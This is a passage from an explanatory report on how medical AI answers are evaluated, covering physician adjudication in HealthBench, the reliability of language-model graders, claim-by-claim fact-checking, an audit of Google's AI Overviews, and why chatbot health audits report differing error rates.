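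NOHARM's 2025 version classed an error as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. If only one or two did, the error was classed as moderate. This rule avoids exaggerating the danger of an error but can also understate it. If each doctor independently had an 80% chance of rating a severe error as severe, only about 51% of severe errors would be classed as severe.

Adjudication is most useful when it reveals what a criterion left unclear. One rubric in the original HealthBench concerned a breastfeeding mother who felt groggy on the antidepressant sertraline. It awarded five points for suggesting caffeine and deducted nine for recommending more caffeine while breastfeeding. The Japanese physicians resolved the contradiction by adding a quantity, explaining that about 200 to 300 mg of caffeine a day has little effect on breast milk. This kept both original concerns and gave later graders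 a clearer rule.

The same rubric gave contradictory points for splitting or skipping doses. The reviewers instead resolved this by turning the reward into a ten-point penalty, because one of them was concerned about withdrawal and relapse. That is probably the safer choice for a test of advice to the public, but the final rubric doesn't show graders that at least one physician had apparently thought the suggestion worth seven points.

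Researchers could find out how much disagreement is error by having a second panel settle the same cases independently. If both panels reached the same verdicts, the original disagreements probably came from mistakes or unclear criteria. If the panels often differed, the cases were open to more than one reasonable judgement. Until someone does this, researchers can publish each physician's verdict with the final label, and report a model's score separately for cases where physicians agreed from the start.

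## Can a language model do the grading?

Running HealthBench once on a single model takes 48,562 verdicts, one for each criterion. Few research groups could pay physicians for that whenever a new model comes out, so a language model usually does the grading. Hisada and colleagues, who adapted HealthBench for Japan, report that commercial graders cost $0.0008 to $0.006 per verdict, which would put a full run at about $40 to $285. But the savings are of little use if the verdicts differ from those physicians would have given.

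### What the grader receives and returns

HealthBench's grader judges one criterion at a time. It receives the criterion's point value and returns a short explanation with a verdict of true ("met") or false ("not met"). Under the prompt's rules for confusing cases, an answer must meet every part of a criterion, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". If a criterion has negative points, the grader must report whether the answer did the bad thing, not whether the answer is good. For example, if the criterion is "tells the person to start aspirin", worth −8 points, a good answer should get a verdict of false because it doesn't give that advice.

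Negatively worded criteria can still cause grading errors. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five graders on a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Two graders passed an invented answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the answer failed, then returned "met". The other, GPT-6 Luna, returned only a score, so the cause of its error is unknown.

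Other graders receive more material. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, the ChronoEvo study, gave GPT-5 the old recommendation, passages from the new guideline, the correct current recommendation and the answer to be graded. GPT-5 returned yes-or-no verdicts and classified errors by type and severity.

The grader that Bergamaschi and colleagues built at Google receives the patient's details, the reference criteria and the answer. It summarises what the reference requires and what the answer proposes, lists the differences, and then picks one of the four grades. The prompt instructs it not to override the reference with outside clinical opinions.

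### Checking the grader against physicians

To validate a grader, researchers have physicians judge a set of answers, run the grader on the same answers and compare the verdicts. OpenAI did this for HealthBench's 34 validated criteria and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. In October 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on 3,000 randomly chosen physician-graded examples and got 0.707. Physicians scored 0.681 when compared with each other.

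These figures suggest that replacing one physician with GPT-4.1 changes the verdicts about as much as replacing that physician with another. This is useful because the alternative would often be a single physician. But the standard is modest, since 0.707 is closer to the 0.5 expected by chance than to perfect agreement.

It also doesn't show that the two would produce the same average score. Many of the individual physicians' quirks cancel out over thousands of judgements, but an automated grader gives every verdict itself. If it tends to fail borderline answers, it lowers every model's score. Macro-F1 doesn't show whether a grader tends to be strict or lenient.

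The 34 validated criteria are also general. Most of HealthBench's score depends on criteria for particular conversations, and a grader could be better or worse at applying those.

Hisada and colleagues tested graders on such criteria, and their results show how much depends on the labels used for comparison.

| Labels used for comparison | Automated graders | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed labels, 77 Japanese cases | 0.795 to 0.851 | 0.858 and 0.898 |
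| Another physician's verdicts, Japanese cases | not reported | 0.756 |
| Individual physicians' verdicts, 52 English cases | 0.667 to 0.674 | 0.728 |

All nine grader set-ups agreed with the final labels more closely than the two physicians agreed with each other. But the final labels are easier to match than one physician's verdicts, because discussion removed some of the mistakes. Both sets of physicians' verdicts scored higher against the final labels than every grader did. That comparison favours the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the labels. A comparison with a physician who took no part in settling the labels would be fairer. The graders also did worse than the physicians on the English cases, where the graders had to match individual physicians' verdicts.

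Graders also disagree with physicians when the physicians agree with each other. Han and Kim left out HealthBench cases with tied votes, so the physicians were unanimous in nearly all the remaining cases. The majority verdict of five models still had a macro-F1 of only 0.681. A fairly small number of mistakes can lower macro-F1 that far, because only about 15% of HealthBench's unanimous cases are "not met", but disagreement between physicians can't explain those mistakes.

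### Too lenient on one test, too strict on another

In ChronoEvo, GPT-5 matched the two surgeons' agreed verdicts on 99.0% of answers for recognising a change, 89.7% for clinical correctness and 85.3% for full incorporation. It was more lenient than the surgeons on full incorporation, passing 57.3% of the 300 answers compared with their 52.0%.

These percentages imply 44 disagreements about full incorporation. GPT-5 was the more lenient grader in 30 of them and the stricter in 14. A split that uneven would be unusual if GPT-5's mistakes were equally likely in both directions, so the leniency is probably real. Its size is uncertain because the difference of 5.3 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points. The benchmark's published rates of full incorporation may be a few points too high, but subtracting 5 points from each model's rate wouldn't reliably correct them, because the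 300 answers over-represented some difficult changes.

The Japanese study found the opposite. Every grader set-up gave lower scores than the physicians' agreed labels. The table shows six of the nine.

| Grader | Macro-F1 | Average score compared with physicians' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 0.851 | −0.046 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −0.141 |
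| Qwen3.8-27B, medium reasoning | 0.825 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning off | 0.824 | −0.192 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | −0.219 |

All the graders judged the same answers, so the spread of 0.17 in average scores comes entirely from the graders. Graders with similar agreement figures can still give different average scores. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same macro-F1, but the average scores they gave differ by 0.05, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

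Being better at answering health questions also didn't make a model a better grader. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote better answers than Qwen3.8-27B on this test but was the worst grader. Letting Qwen reason before its verdict made it stricter and lowered its agreement with physicians, possibly because a grader that reasons at length reads criteria more literally than a physician would.

The two studies found grading errors in opposite directions, perhaps because the grading tasks differ. To judge full incorporation, GPT-5 has to notice what is missing from an answer, and it grades too leniently when it overlooks an omission. HealthBench's criteria describe particular content, and a grader that requires explicit wording will fail answers that a physician accepts as close enough. Whatever the reason, a correction worked out on one test shouldn't be applied to another.

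### What Google's 89% agreement means

Google's grader and a physician gave the same grade on the four-point scale to 178 of 200 AI-written plans (89.0%). They were at most one grade apart on 192 plans (96.0%).

The appendix shows two reasons to expect lower agreement on new cases. First, Bergamaschi and colleagues tuned the grader's prompt on these same 200 cases. The prompt contains many narrow exceptions, such as which blood tests an answer may leave out, and some may fit these cases better than new ones. Second, the physicians saw a rating from an earlier version of the grader before giving their own. They could confirm or correct it, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just been shown.

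Physicians gave the top grade to 158 of the 200 plans, so a grader that gave every plan the top grade would have matched them 79% of the time. The study's breakdown of the grades implies a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.67. The automated grader gave the top grade to 13 of the 42 plans that physicians marked down, and it marked down 8 of the 158 that physicians gave the top grade. These errors mostly cancel out in the average, with adherence at 81.5% by the grader's marks and 79.0% by the physicians', but they matter to anyone who wants to know which plans were faulty. Only one physician rated each plan, so there is no figure for how well physicians would agree with each other on this scale.

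The grader was at least consistent, giving the same grade 98.5% of the time when it graded the same plans again. Rewriting the plans at more than twice the length, with the same clinical actions, left 96.0% of grades unchanged, which is good evidence that padding alone doesn't raise a grade. It doesn't show whether a model can raise its grade by recommending more tests. The study validated the grader on AI plans but also used it on plans written by primary care physicians, whose terse notes look quite different.

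### Do yes-or-no criteria make graders more reliable?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a large improvement from replacing broad ratings with narrow yes-or-no criteria. Their system, RubricsTree, has more than 100 such criteria for grading health assistants that use data from wearable devices and medical records. A physician-led panel developed the criteria from 4,000 real questions. For each new question, a language model selects the relevant criteria, and a grader checks each one. The system divides weight equally at every branch of the tree, so nobody sets the weights by hand.

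The baseline was an existing method in which a model rates answers against general principles. Six experts who had not helped write the criteria provided the labels.

| Agreement with experts | General principles | RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores (intraclass correlation) | 0.291 | 0.876 |
| Individual criteria (kappa) | 0.431 | 0.787 |
| Kappa on questions about action plans | 0.364 | 0.806 |
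| Kappa on questions about symptoms | 0.540 | 0.724 |

RubricsTree also lowered its score in more than 93% of cases when the researchers deliberately gave the assistant inappropriate instructions or inaccurate user data.

Such large gains are unlikely to come from chance, but the yes-or-no format may not explain all of them. RubricsTree also uses criteria written by experts and removes irrelevant ones. Some of the gain also comes from asking easier questions, since "Does the answer mention the user's resting heart rate?" is easier for anyone to judge than "Is the answer helpful?" Easier questions are still worthwhile if together they cover what matters.

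### How far can the grader move a model's score?

With GPT-4o mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1, the HealthBench scores that Inspect Evals measured differ from OpenAI's in a regular way.

| Model | Conversations in Inspect Evals' run | Graded by GPT-4o mini | OpenAI's original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5,000 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 5,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 250 | 0.387 | 0.35 |
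| o1 | 250 | 0.398 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 250 | 0.466 | 0.52 |
| o3 | 250 | 0.505 | 0.60 |

Sampling error is the variation that comes from testing on one set of conversations instead of another. For o3, the standard error is 0.021, which gives a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. The score differs from OpenAI's by 0.095, more than twice that margin. Sampling error shrinks as a test gets larger, and would be only about 0.01 on all 5,000 conversations, but an error that the grader makes consistently does not shrink. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, both scores come from the full set of conversations, and they still differ by 0.06.

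Changing the grader raised the weakest model's score and lowered the strongest model's score the most. A grader that makes more random mistakes would have this effect, because it fails some good answers and passes some bad ones, which pushes all scores towards the middle. Results on HealthBench Consensus fit this explanation. Leading models meet nearly all of its criteria, so most of a grader's mistakes there lower their scores. The measured error rates for o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 19% to 22%, compared with 8% to 12% in OpenAI's paper.

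The grader may not be the only cause, because the models wrote new answers for these runs and the original version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer available. Inspect Evals also compared three inexpensive graders with the physicians' verdicts and found no statistically significant difference between them, but GPT-4.1 was not one of the three. The Japanese study is better evidence of the grader's influence because its graders judged the same answers.

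Comparisons made with a single grader can be more reliable than the scores themselves. Hisada and colleagues graded nine models' answers with both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen. The two graders agreed on 86.0% of verdicts, and adapting the rubrics raised the average score by almost the same amount with each (0.035 and 0.036).

### Clearer rubrics can produce agreement on the wrong answer

When graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether a language model could fix such criteria without human help. Five models graded a set of examples, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the criteria on which they disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria. The researchers then graded new examples with each version of the criteria, using more than 129,000 requests.

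On a test of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the graders' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other criteria had almost no effect. The graders' agreement with human experts did not improve. It changed by −0.007, with a range of −0.037 to 0.021.

On HealthBench, rewriting the criteria did not make the graders agree more with each other. Their agreement with physicians fell from 0.681 to 0.659, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The procedure changed only five of the 34 criteria, covering 15% of the cases, so this was a weak test of the idea in medicine.

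The result on news summaries could also occur with health advice. Suppose graders disagree about whether "can occasionally cause bleeding" counts as a warning of serious bleeding, and an editor adds a sentence to the criterion saying that it does. Every grader would then pass the answer, but if physicians consider the warning too weak, the graders that had failed it were right. The disagreement shows where the wording is ambiguous, but someone has to ask physicians what they meant by it.

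The rest of the prompt also affects how well a model grades. In an additional comparison, HealthBench's official grading prompt scored 0.619 against physicians, while a plainer prompt that asked only for a verdict scored 0.681. The official prompt asks for an explanation first, which makes mistakes easier to audit but did not reduce them in this comparison.

### When the grader's own knowledge is out of date

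Some criteria state the correct advice. A grader needs no knowledge of aspirin to check whether a response "advises against starting daily aspirin at 60 or older". Other criteria, such as "contains no factually incorrect information", require the grader to supply the facts. HealthBench's grading prompt includes no clinical guideline, so for these criteria the grader relies on what it learned in training.

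An outdated grader may pass the sample reply's claim that aspirin prevents colorectal cancer, because that claim matched official advice until 2022. It may also mark new advice as wrong. *Does the Citation Matter?* used GPT-4.1 to grade search summaries that Google produced in September 2026. GPT-4.1 was already in use when HealthBench came out in May 2025, so it can't have learned the lower threshold for blood pressure drugs from the guideline published that August. It could therefore mark down a summary that stated the new threshold correctly.

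The evidence that this happens is indirect. In Google's tests, Gemini models often gave outdated advice when answering from memory, and there is no obvious reason a model would know more when grading than when answering. The number of verdicts this changes is unknown. Only some criteria depend on the grader's knowledge, and few of those concern advice that has changed recently.

Ordinary validation would not detect the problem. The physicians' verdicts for HealthBench date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 has not changed since, so its macro-F1 was almost the same in October 2026 as at the benchmark's launch. The measurement is repeatable, but it doesn't test whether GPT-4.1 can grade advice based on 2026 guidelines.

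### One family of models can write, check and grade the same test

GPT-5 built ChronoEvo's answer key and graded the answers, and the three models that scored highest come from its developer, OpenAI. In Google's study, Gemini models built the answer key, graded the answers, and were the only models tested.

Related models may misread a guideline in the same way. Suppose GPT-5 reads a guideline as recommending a drug for all adults above some threshold, when the text restricts it to people with diabetes. If GPT-5 repeats the mistake when verifying the item, the error enters the answer key. A related model that makes the same mistake then gets full marks, while a model from another developer that reads the guideline correctly gets none.

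Han and Kim found modest evidence that models from the same developer grade alike. On HealthBench, three Claude models had an average kappa of 0.410 with each other, compared with 0.378 for three small models from different developers. The gap was larger on news summaries (0.707 compared with 0.578). The groups also differed in model size, so having the same developer may not explain the higher agreement.

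ChronoEvo used GPT-5.6 Sol to regrade all 1,709 of Qwen3-4B's answers. Its verdicts on full incorporation matched GPT-5's in 88.5% of cases, and the gap between recognising changes and fully incorporating them was nearly the same under both graders. But both graders come from OpenAI, and neither comparison included answers written by an OpenAI model, so the check can't show whether GPT-5 favours answers from OpenAI models.

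### Safeguards

The most direct way to protect a grader against outdated knowledge is to put the current recommendation in its prompt. For scenarios about recent guideline changes, Google's grader received the specific change and a checklist based on it. The reference text must be current, and the grader still has to use judgement. In ChronoEvo, GPT-5 was given the correct recommendation and still disagreed with the surgeons about clinical correctness on one answer in ten.

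A second grader from another developer helps to detect favouritism. Hisada and colleagues decided in advance that whenever a grader shared a developer with a model being tested, they would also report that model's rank under the second grader. Researchers can do this by regrading saved answers, without running the models again. A ranking is unreliable if it changes with the grader, but even if it stays the same, both graders may share a mistake, as the experiment with rewritten rubrics suggests.

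Only people can determine whether the grader is right, so physicians need to check a sample of its verdicts. They should judge each answer before seeing the grader's verdict, and the sample should exclude cases used to tune the prompt. The Japanese study allowed a physician 15 minutes to review a case's rubric and grade one answer. At that rate, checking 300 answers would take 75 hours.

A random sample of that size can show whether a grader is generally strict or lenient, but it contains few dangerous errors. Physicians would see about three if 1% of answers are dangerous. Researchers can add answers that either grader marked as dangerous and answers on which the graders disagreed. The random sample should still include answers that both graders passed, because physicians would not otherwise see a dangerous omission that both graders missed.

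## Can accuracy be measured by checking each statement against a source?

Researchers can also grade an answer by splitting it into separate claims, looking for evidence on each one and reporting the share that the evidence supports. Unlike a rubric, this method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what a good answer should contain, so it can be used on any question.

### Splitting an answer into claims

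FActScore, the best-known system of this kind, was developed on short biographies. A sentence such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" makes sense on its own, so a model can look it up. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to medical advice, which is harder to split into claims that make sense on their own. It gives GPT-4o mini one sentence at a time, with the surrounding text and eight worked examples, and the model rewrites the sentence as standalone claims. A second model then judges each claim true or false.

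> factuality score = claims judged true ÷ all claims extracted

Some sentences, such as "I spoke with your doctor", can't be checked against any medical source. Commands such as "Take ibuprofen for your pain" have to be turned into statements before they can be checked. The most serious problem is advice that holds only under a condition. One reply in the study told a patient that if a test was rare, the doctors might recommend a specialist who knew it better. FActScore's method turned this into "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The reply claimed neither of the first two, and the third omits the condition.

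The same could happen to the sample aspirin reply, whose main advice depends on the person's heart risk and bleeding risk. Splitting it carelessly would produce "Your risk is 10% or higher", which nobody can check, and "Daily low-dose aspirin may be worth starting", which is too broad. A usable claim has to keep both conditions and include the person's age from an earlier sentence.

Different methods extract very different numbers of claims from the same text. Huang and colleagues compared methods on 300 answers, produced by having a language model expand doctors' Reddit replies with explanations and sympathetic remarks. On average, FActScore extracted 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 13.6 and VeriScore 3.9. At those averages, one false claim lowers an answer's score by 3.5 percentage points under FActScore and by 26 under VeriScore. VeriScore also found no claims to check in 15% of the answers,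 although nearly all of them contained medical information.

The researchers labelled claims by hand for only three answers. They considered 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers are too few to estimate error rates, but they illustrate the trade-off. Most of FActScore's claims were invalid, while VeriScore's were nearly all valid but left out most of the content of the answers.

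The score also changed when Huang and colleagues used different evidence: a model's own knowledge, the doctor's original reply, or five passages retrieved from medical literature and textbooks. They removed Wikipedia from the library because it sometimes returned the plots of medical dramas. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* describes another system, FAITH, which checks claims against a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships. A factuality score therefore means little unless it is reported with the splitting method and the evidence used.

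### Fully supported and still outdated

Two sentences of the sample reply give its main advice and the reasons for it. They contain three claims, which the table compares with the Task Force's two statements on aspirin.

| Claim | 2016 statement | 2022 statement |
|---|---|---|
| At 67, with a ten-year risk of at least 10% and no raised risk of bleeding, starting 81 mg of aspirin a day may be worthwhile | Supported | Contradicted |
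| Aspirin lowers the chance of a first heart attack | Supported | Supported |
| Long-term aspirin use reduces the risk of colorectal cancer | Supported | Not supported |
| **Share supported** | **3 of 3** | **1 of 3** |

The reply gets a perfect score when checked against a real document from a respected panel, even though its first sentence and half of its second are outdated. A checker that treated the second sentence as a single claim would miss that only half of it is outdated.

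An outdated claim can still pass when the library holds both the old and new statements. MedScore retrieves the passages most relevant to each claim, and an outdated claim will probably resemble the outdated document more closely than its replacement. The simplest protection is to remove superseded documents from the library before checking. Researchers could also check each claim against both editions to distinguish outdated advice from invented advice.

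### Do citations support the answers they are attached to?

When an answer cites sources, a checker can measure how well they support it by comparing each statement with the page cited for it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this check for medical answers in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They found that between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

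Support rates look lower when measured by response than by statement. For example, if sources support 70% of statements and failures are independent, a response with five statements has a 17% chance of being fully supported.

The result also depends on how much of the source the checker reads. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, then asked them 222 invented clinical questions. The models had to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The figure rose to 85.1% when an automated judge looked for the missing support in the sections Claude had been given.

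Most of these claims therefore matched the guideline, but the quotations did not fully support them. In one answer, Claude recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia. Its quotation included the dose and purpose but not the starting week. GPT-5.4's quotations were more complete. They fully supported 75.6% of its claims, and the figure rose to 92.7% after the search. The judge agreed closely with two human annotators on 70 cases, though both were authors of the study.

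These models were given the right guideline. Public search tools have to find their own sources, and their results are much worse.

### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries written by Google's Gemini model that appear above ordinary search results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, researchers at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 English-language health questions from HealthBench between September 16 and 18, 2026. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. The overviews averaged 283 words. About 9% cited no sources, and the rest listed an average of 8.5.

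The researchers first compared each overview's sources with the top five ordinary results for the same question. The overviews cited only 44.4% of these top results. Ordinary results came more often from academic health systems and government services. Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of ordinary results and 4.7% of the overviews' citations, while WebMD supplied 1.4% of ordinary results and 2.0% of citations. Part of this difference may come from comparing five results with a longer list of citations, since ordinary results further down the page could also be more commercial.

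A script then scored the pages on six standard signs of credibility, such as a named author with credentials or a disclosure of funding. Ordinary results scored higher on four of the six, but the differences were small. The largest was 0.64 against 0.59, on whether a qualified person or institution was responsible for the page. The sign called "currency" only requires a page to show a date, so a page from 2016 that recommends aspirin could pass.

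To measure grounding, the researchers divided the overviews into 24,060 statements, mostly single paragraphs or bullet points. They could check about half of these against a cited page. Another 20.8% were factual statements without a citation, and the rest were headings, conversational text or statements whose sources they could not fully read.

HallOumi, a small model trained to check text against documents, found support for 47.1% of the checkable statements. One of the unsupported statements was in an overview answering a parent who asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

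HallOumi was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67, but HallOumi marked only 51 of those as supported (76.1%). It correctly rejected 30 of the other 33 (90.9%). The researchers used these rates to correct the result with a formula from medical screening, where tests also miss some cases and raise false alarms.

> corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

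Cited pages therefore supported an estimated 56.7% of the checkable statements. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

Finally, GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

| Criteria | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| All | 38.2% |
| Accuracy | 54.2% |
| Completeness | 21.6% |
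| Context awareness | 32.3% |
| Communication quality | 64.7% |

The overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy, but missing content accounted for 89% of the points they lost, and false or harmful statements for the other 11%. On emergencies, the overviews referred people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

Of the 2,065 overviews whose rubric named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made such a claim. One example is that checking blood levels every two weeks is enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% is not a rate for all health questions, because physicians tend to name an error where they expect one. Overviews that made such a claim were about 13% of all overviews in the audit.

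### Why was grounding unrelated to accuracy?

Overviews with a larger share of supported statements did not score higher on the physicians' rubrics. The correlation between that share and an overview's combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

The Northwestern researchers suggest three explanations. The cited pages may themselves be outdated or disagree with medical consensus, so statements that match them repeat bad advice. Gemini may answer mostly from what it learned in training. Or it may write the answer first and then look for pages that seem to match. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) offers some evidence that the third is possible. It examined the inner workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents and, according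 to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, found that whether the model attaches a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. Telling the explanations apart for Google would require running Gemini on the same questions without search.

A fourth explanation, which requires no assumptions about how Gemini works, is that the overviews lost most of their points for omissions, which can't be detected by checking the statements they contain. The correlation between support rate and rubric score could therefore be weak even if every true statement were supported and every false one unsupported. The support rates are also imprecise because they are based on about four checkable statements per overview, and random error in either measure pushes a correlation towards zero. It would be better to test whether unsupported statements are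 false more often than supported ones.

Grounded answers were more often correct in at least one other setting. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that answers dermatology questions from a library of guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians judged whether each cited source supported the assistant's answer. Answers were correct 92.9% of the time when at least one cited source supported them, compared with 65.8% when none did.

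The two results are compatible. The dermatology questions were multiple-choice, so each answer made one main claim and could not lose marks for omissions. The library also contained mostly professional sources, whereas Google's overviews drew on the open web. But easy questions may explain some of the 27-point gap, because good sources for them are easy to find and the model would have answered them correctly without those sources. Physicians who already believed an answer may also have been quicker to see support for it, although they were asked to judge accuracy and support separately.

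Chanda and colleagues also found that a citation makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and the assistant then gave a wrong one. Physicians who saw no supporting citation kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported the assistant kept theirs in 8 of 23.

### How far can the audit's numbers be trusted?

HealthBench's questions were written for a chatbot and averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search. About 40% came from conversations with several turns, and for these the researchers joined the user's messages into a single query. These queries were sent to Google without the chatbot's replies, so some must have been hard to follow.

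This seems to have had little effect on the main results. On 1,714 single-turn questions of 44 words or fewer, HallOumi's uncorrected support rate was 49.9% instead of 47.1%, and the combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6% instead of 39.3%. The correlation between grounding and that score rose to 0.06, statistically significant but still very weak. The share of overviews without citations fell from 9.4% to 5.8%.

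The rubrics favour longer replies, and the researchers think this lowered the overviews' completeness scores, but length probably isn't the whole explanation. A 283-word overview has roughly 1,700 characters, about as many as GPT-6 Astra's average HealthBench reply, and Astra earned 56.9% of the points before any adjustment for length. The comparison is loose because Astra answered the full set of conversations and saw every turn.

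Both graders were automated. The comparison of GPT-4.1 with physicians covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, and the Northwestern team had no clinicians to check the specific ones. The 22.2% figure is particularly sensitive to grading mistakes, because a single false alarm counts against an overview. If a rubric named three claims to avoid and GPT-4.1 wrongly reported each of them 3% of the time, about 9% of faultless overviews would fail.

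The correction for HallOumi's strictness doesn't address another weakness in the support rate. When some of a statement's sources were unreadable, the researchers counted the statement as supported if a readable page backed it, but excluded it if none did. This removed 2,618 statements. HallOumi's rate of 47.1% would be 39% if all of them were unsupported and 56% if all were supported.

Other measurements of the same product are more favourable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that only 11% of claims lacked support from the cited pages. However, its questions were simpler and mostly not about health, and it used a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to check the claims. The audit's figures are more reliable for comparisons, such as between accuracy and completeness, than as exact rates.

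### What does each method miss?

Checking each statement can catch errors that no physician thought to include in a rubric. A rubric about a child's bumped head might give points for listing warning signs and deduct them for missing an emergency, but it would not cover advice to keep the child awake unless its author had anticipated it. Statement checking also shows which claim is wrong, and it can detect one that goes slightly beyond its source, for example by extending advice for people with diabetes to everyone. Zhang and colleagues found such overstatements of scope or strength in the answers of all 14 models, though missing details were far more common.

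The method does not detect omissions. A reply containing only the true sentence about aspirin and heart attacks would score 100%. A model could also raise its score by leaving out true and useful advice that is hard to source. An answer with eight supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 80%, and deleting the two raises it to 100%, even if one of them was the warning about bleeding.

If every statement counts equally, a wrong dose lowers the score no more than a wrong date, and a reply with nineteen true claims and one fatal instruction scores 95%. Statement checking can also pass advice that is true in general but dangerous for the person asking, such as someone who takes a blood thinner. Even if the question mentions the blood thinner, a checker that is given only the claim and its source won't have that information.

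Rubrics can handle all of these cases, but only if the people who wrote them anticipated the cases. Researchers could therefore use a rubric to check the main recommendation and the essential warnings, and a statement check for everything else in the same answer. The statement check would need the person's details as well as the claim.

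## Why do audits of public chatbots report such different error rates?

Most people learn about chatbots' accuracy from news stories about audits, in which researchers ask public chatbots health questions and experts rate the answers. Stories published in 2026 gave very different figures. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported that a fifth of answers were "highly problematic", while other stories about the same audit said that half were problematic. In June, *Here's how often AI 'doctors' get things wrong, according to human experts* (KTVU, 2026) reported 76% accuracy. In October, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries* (Yesil, 2026) reported a 24% error rate.

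The June and October stories describe the same study of 212 answers, from a contest at Penn State University in autumn 2024, so the October story does not independently confirm the June one. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) describe the contest in *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* The "highly problematic" figure comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* by Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026), in *BMJ Open*. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) announced another audit, of the sources that chatbots cite about stem cell treatment.

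| | Tiller and colleagues | Mingole and colleagues | Simon Fraser University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 per chatbot: 10 each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance | 212 real or imagined health concerns | 540 queries about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy |
| How chosen | Researchers designed them to push chatbots towards misinformation or contraindicated advice | 34 students and staff submitted them to a contest with prizes | Researchers picked common questions and tested them in five cities |
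| Chatbots | ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, Meta AI (Llama 3.3), Grok 2, DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (140 answers), ChatGPT-3.5 (40), ChatGPT-4o (26), Llama 3 8B (6) | ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Llama |
| Test date | February 2025 | Autumn 2024 | None in the announcement |
| Scale | Non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic | Validity from 0 (very low) to 5 (very high), with 3 or more counted as accurate | Type of organisation behind each link |
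| Raters | Two experts per topic | Nine board-certified physicians, one per answer | Number and training not in the announcement |
| Agreement | No figure in the abstract | Impossible to calculate with one rater per answer | No figure in the announcement |
| Result | 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly problematic | 76.2% accurate | 23.4% of 5,025 links led to businesses selling treatments |

Simon Fraser's 23.4% measures how often chatbots link to sellers, not how accurate their answers are, so its closeness to Penn State's error rate is a coincidence. A chatbot could correctly answer that stem cells don't cure Alzheimer's disease and still link to a clinic that sells them. The share of links leading to sellers ranged from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Llama. About 17% of the for-profit links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that nobody had asked about. The researchers suspect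 that these clinics had published pages about stem cells to attract search traffic.

### One set of ratings, three error rates

Penn State's 76.2% accuracy rate includes answers that physicians rated 3 for validity, labelled "average". Physicians gave 34% of the answers a 4 and 22% a 5, so 56% were rated above "average". The table shows how the error rate changes if the cutoff for accuracy is one point higher or lower.

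| Ratings counted as errors | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 44% |
| 0 to 2 (the published definition) | 24% |
| 0 and 1 | roughly 13% to 19% |

The last figure is an estimate because the paper doesn't give the number of answers rated 2. The averages and standard deviations of the ratings limit what that number could be.

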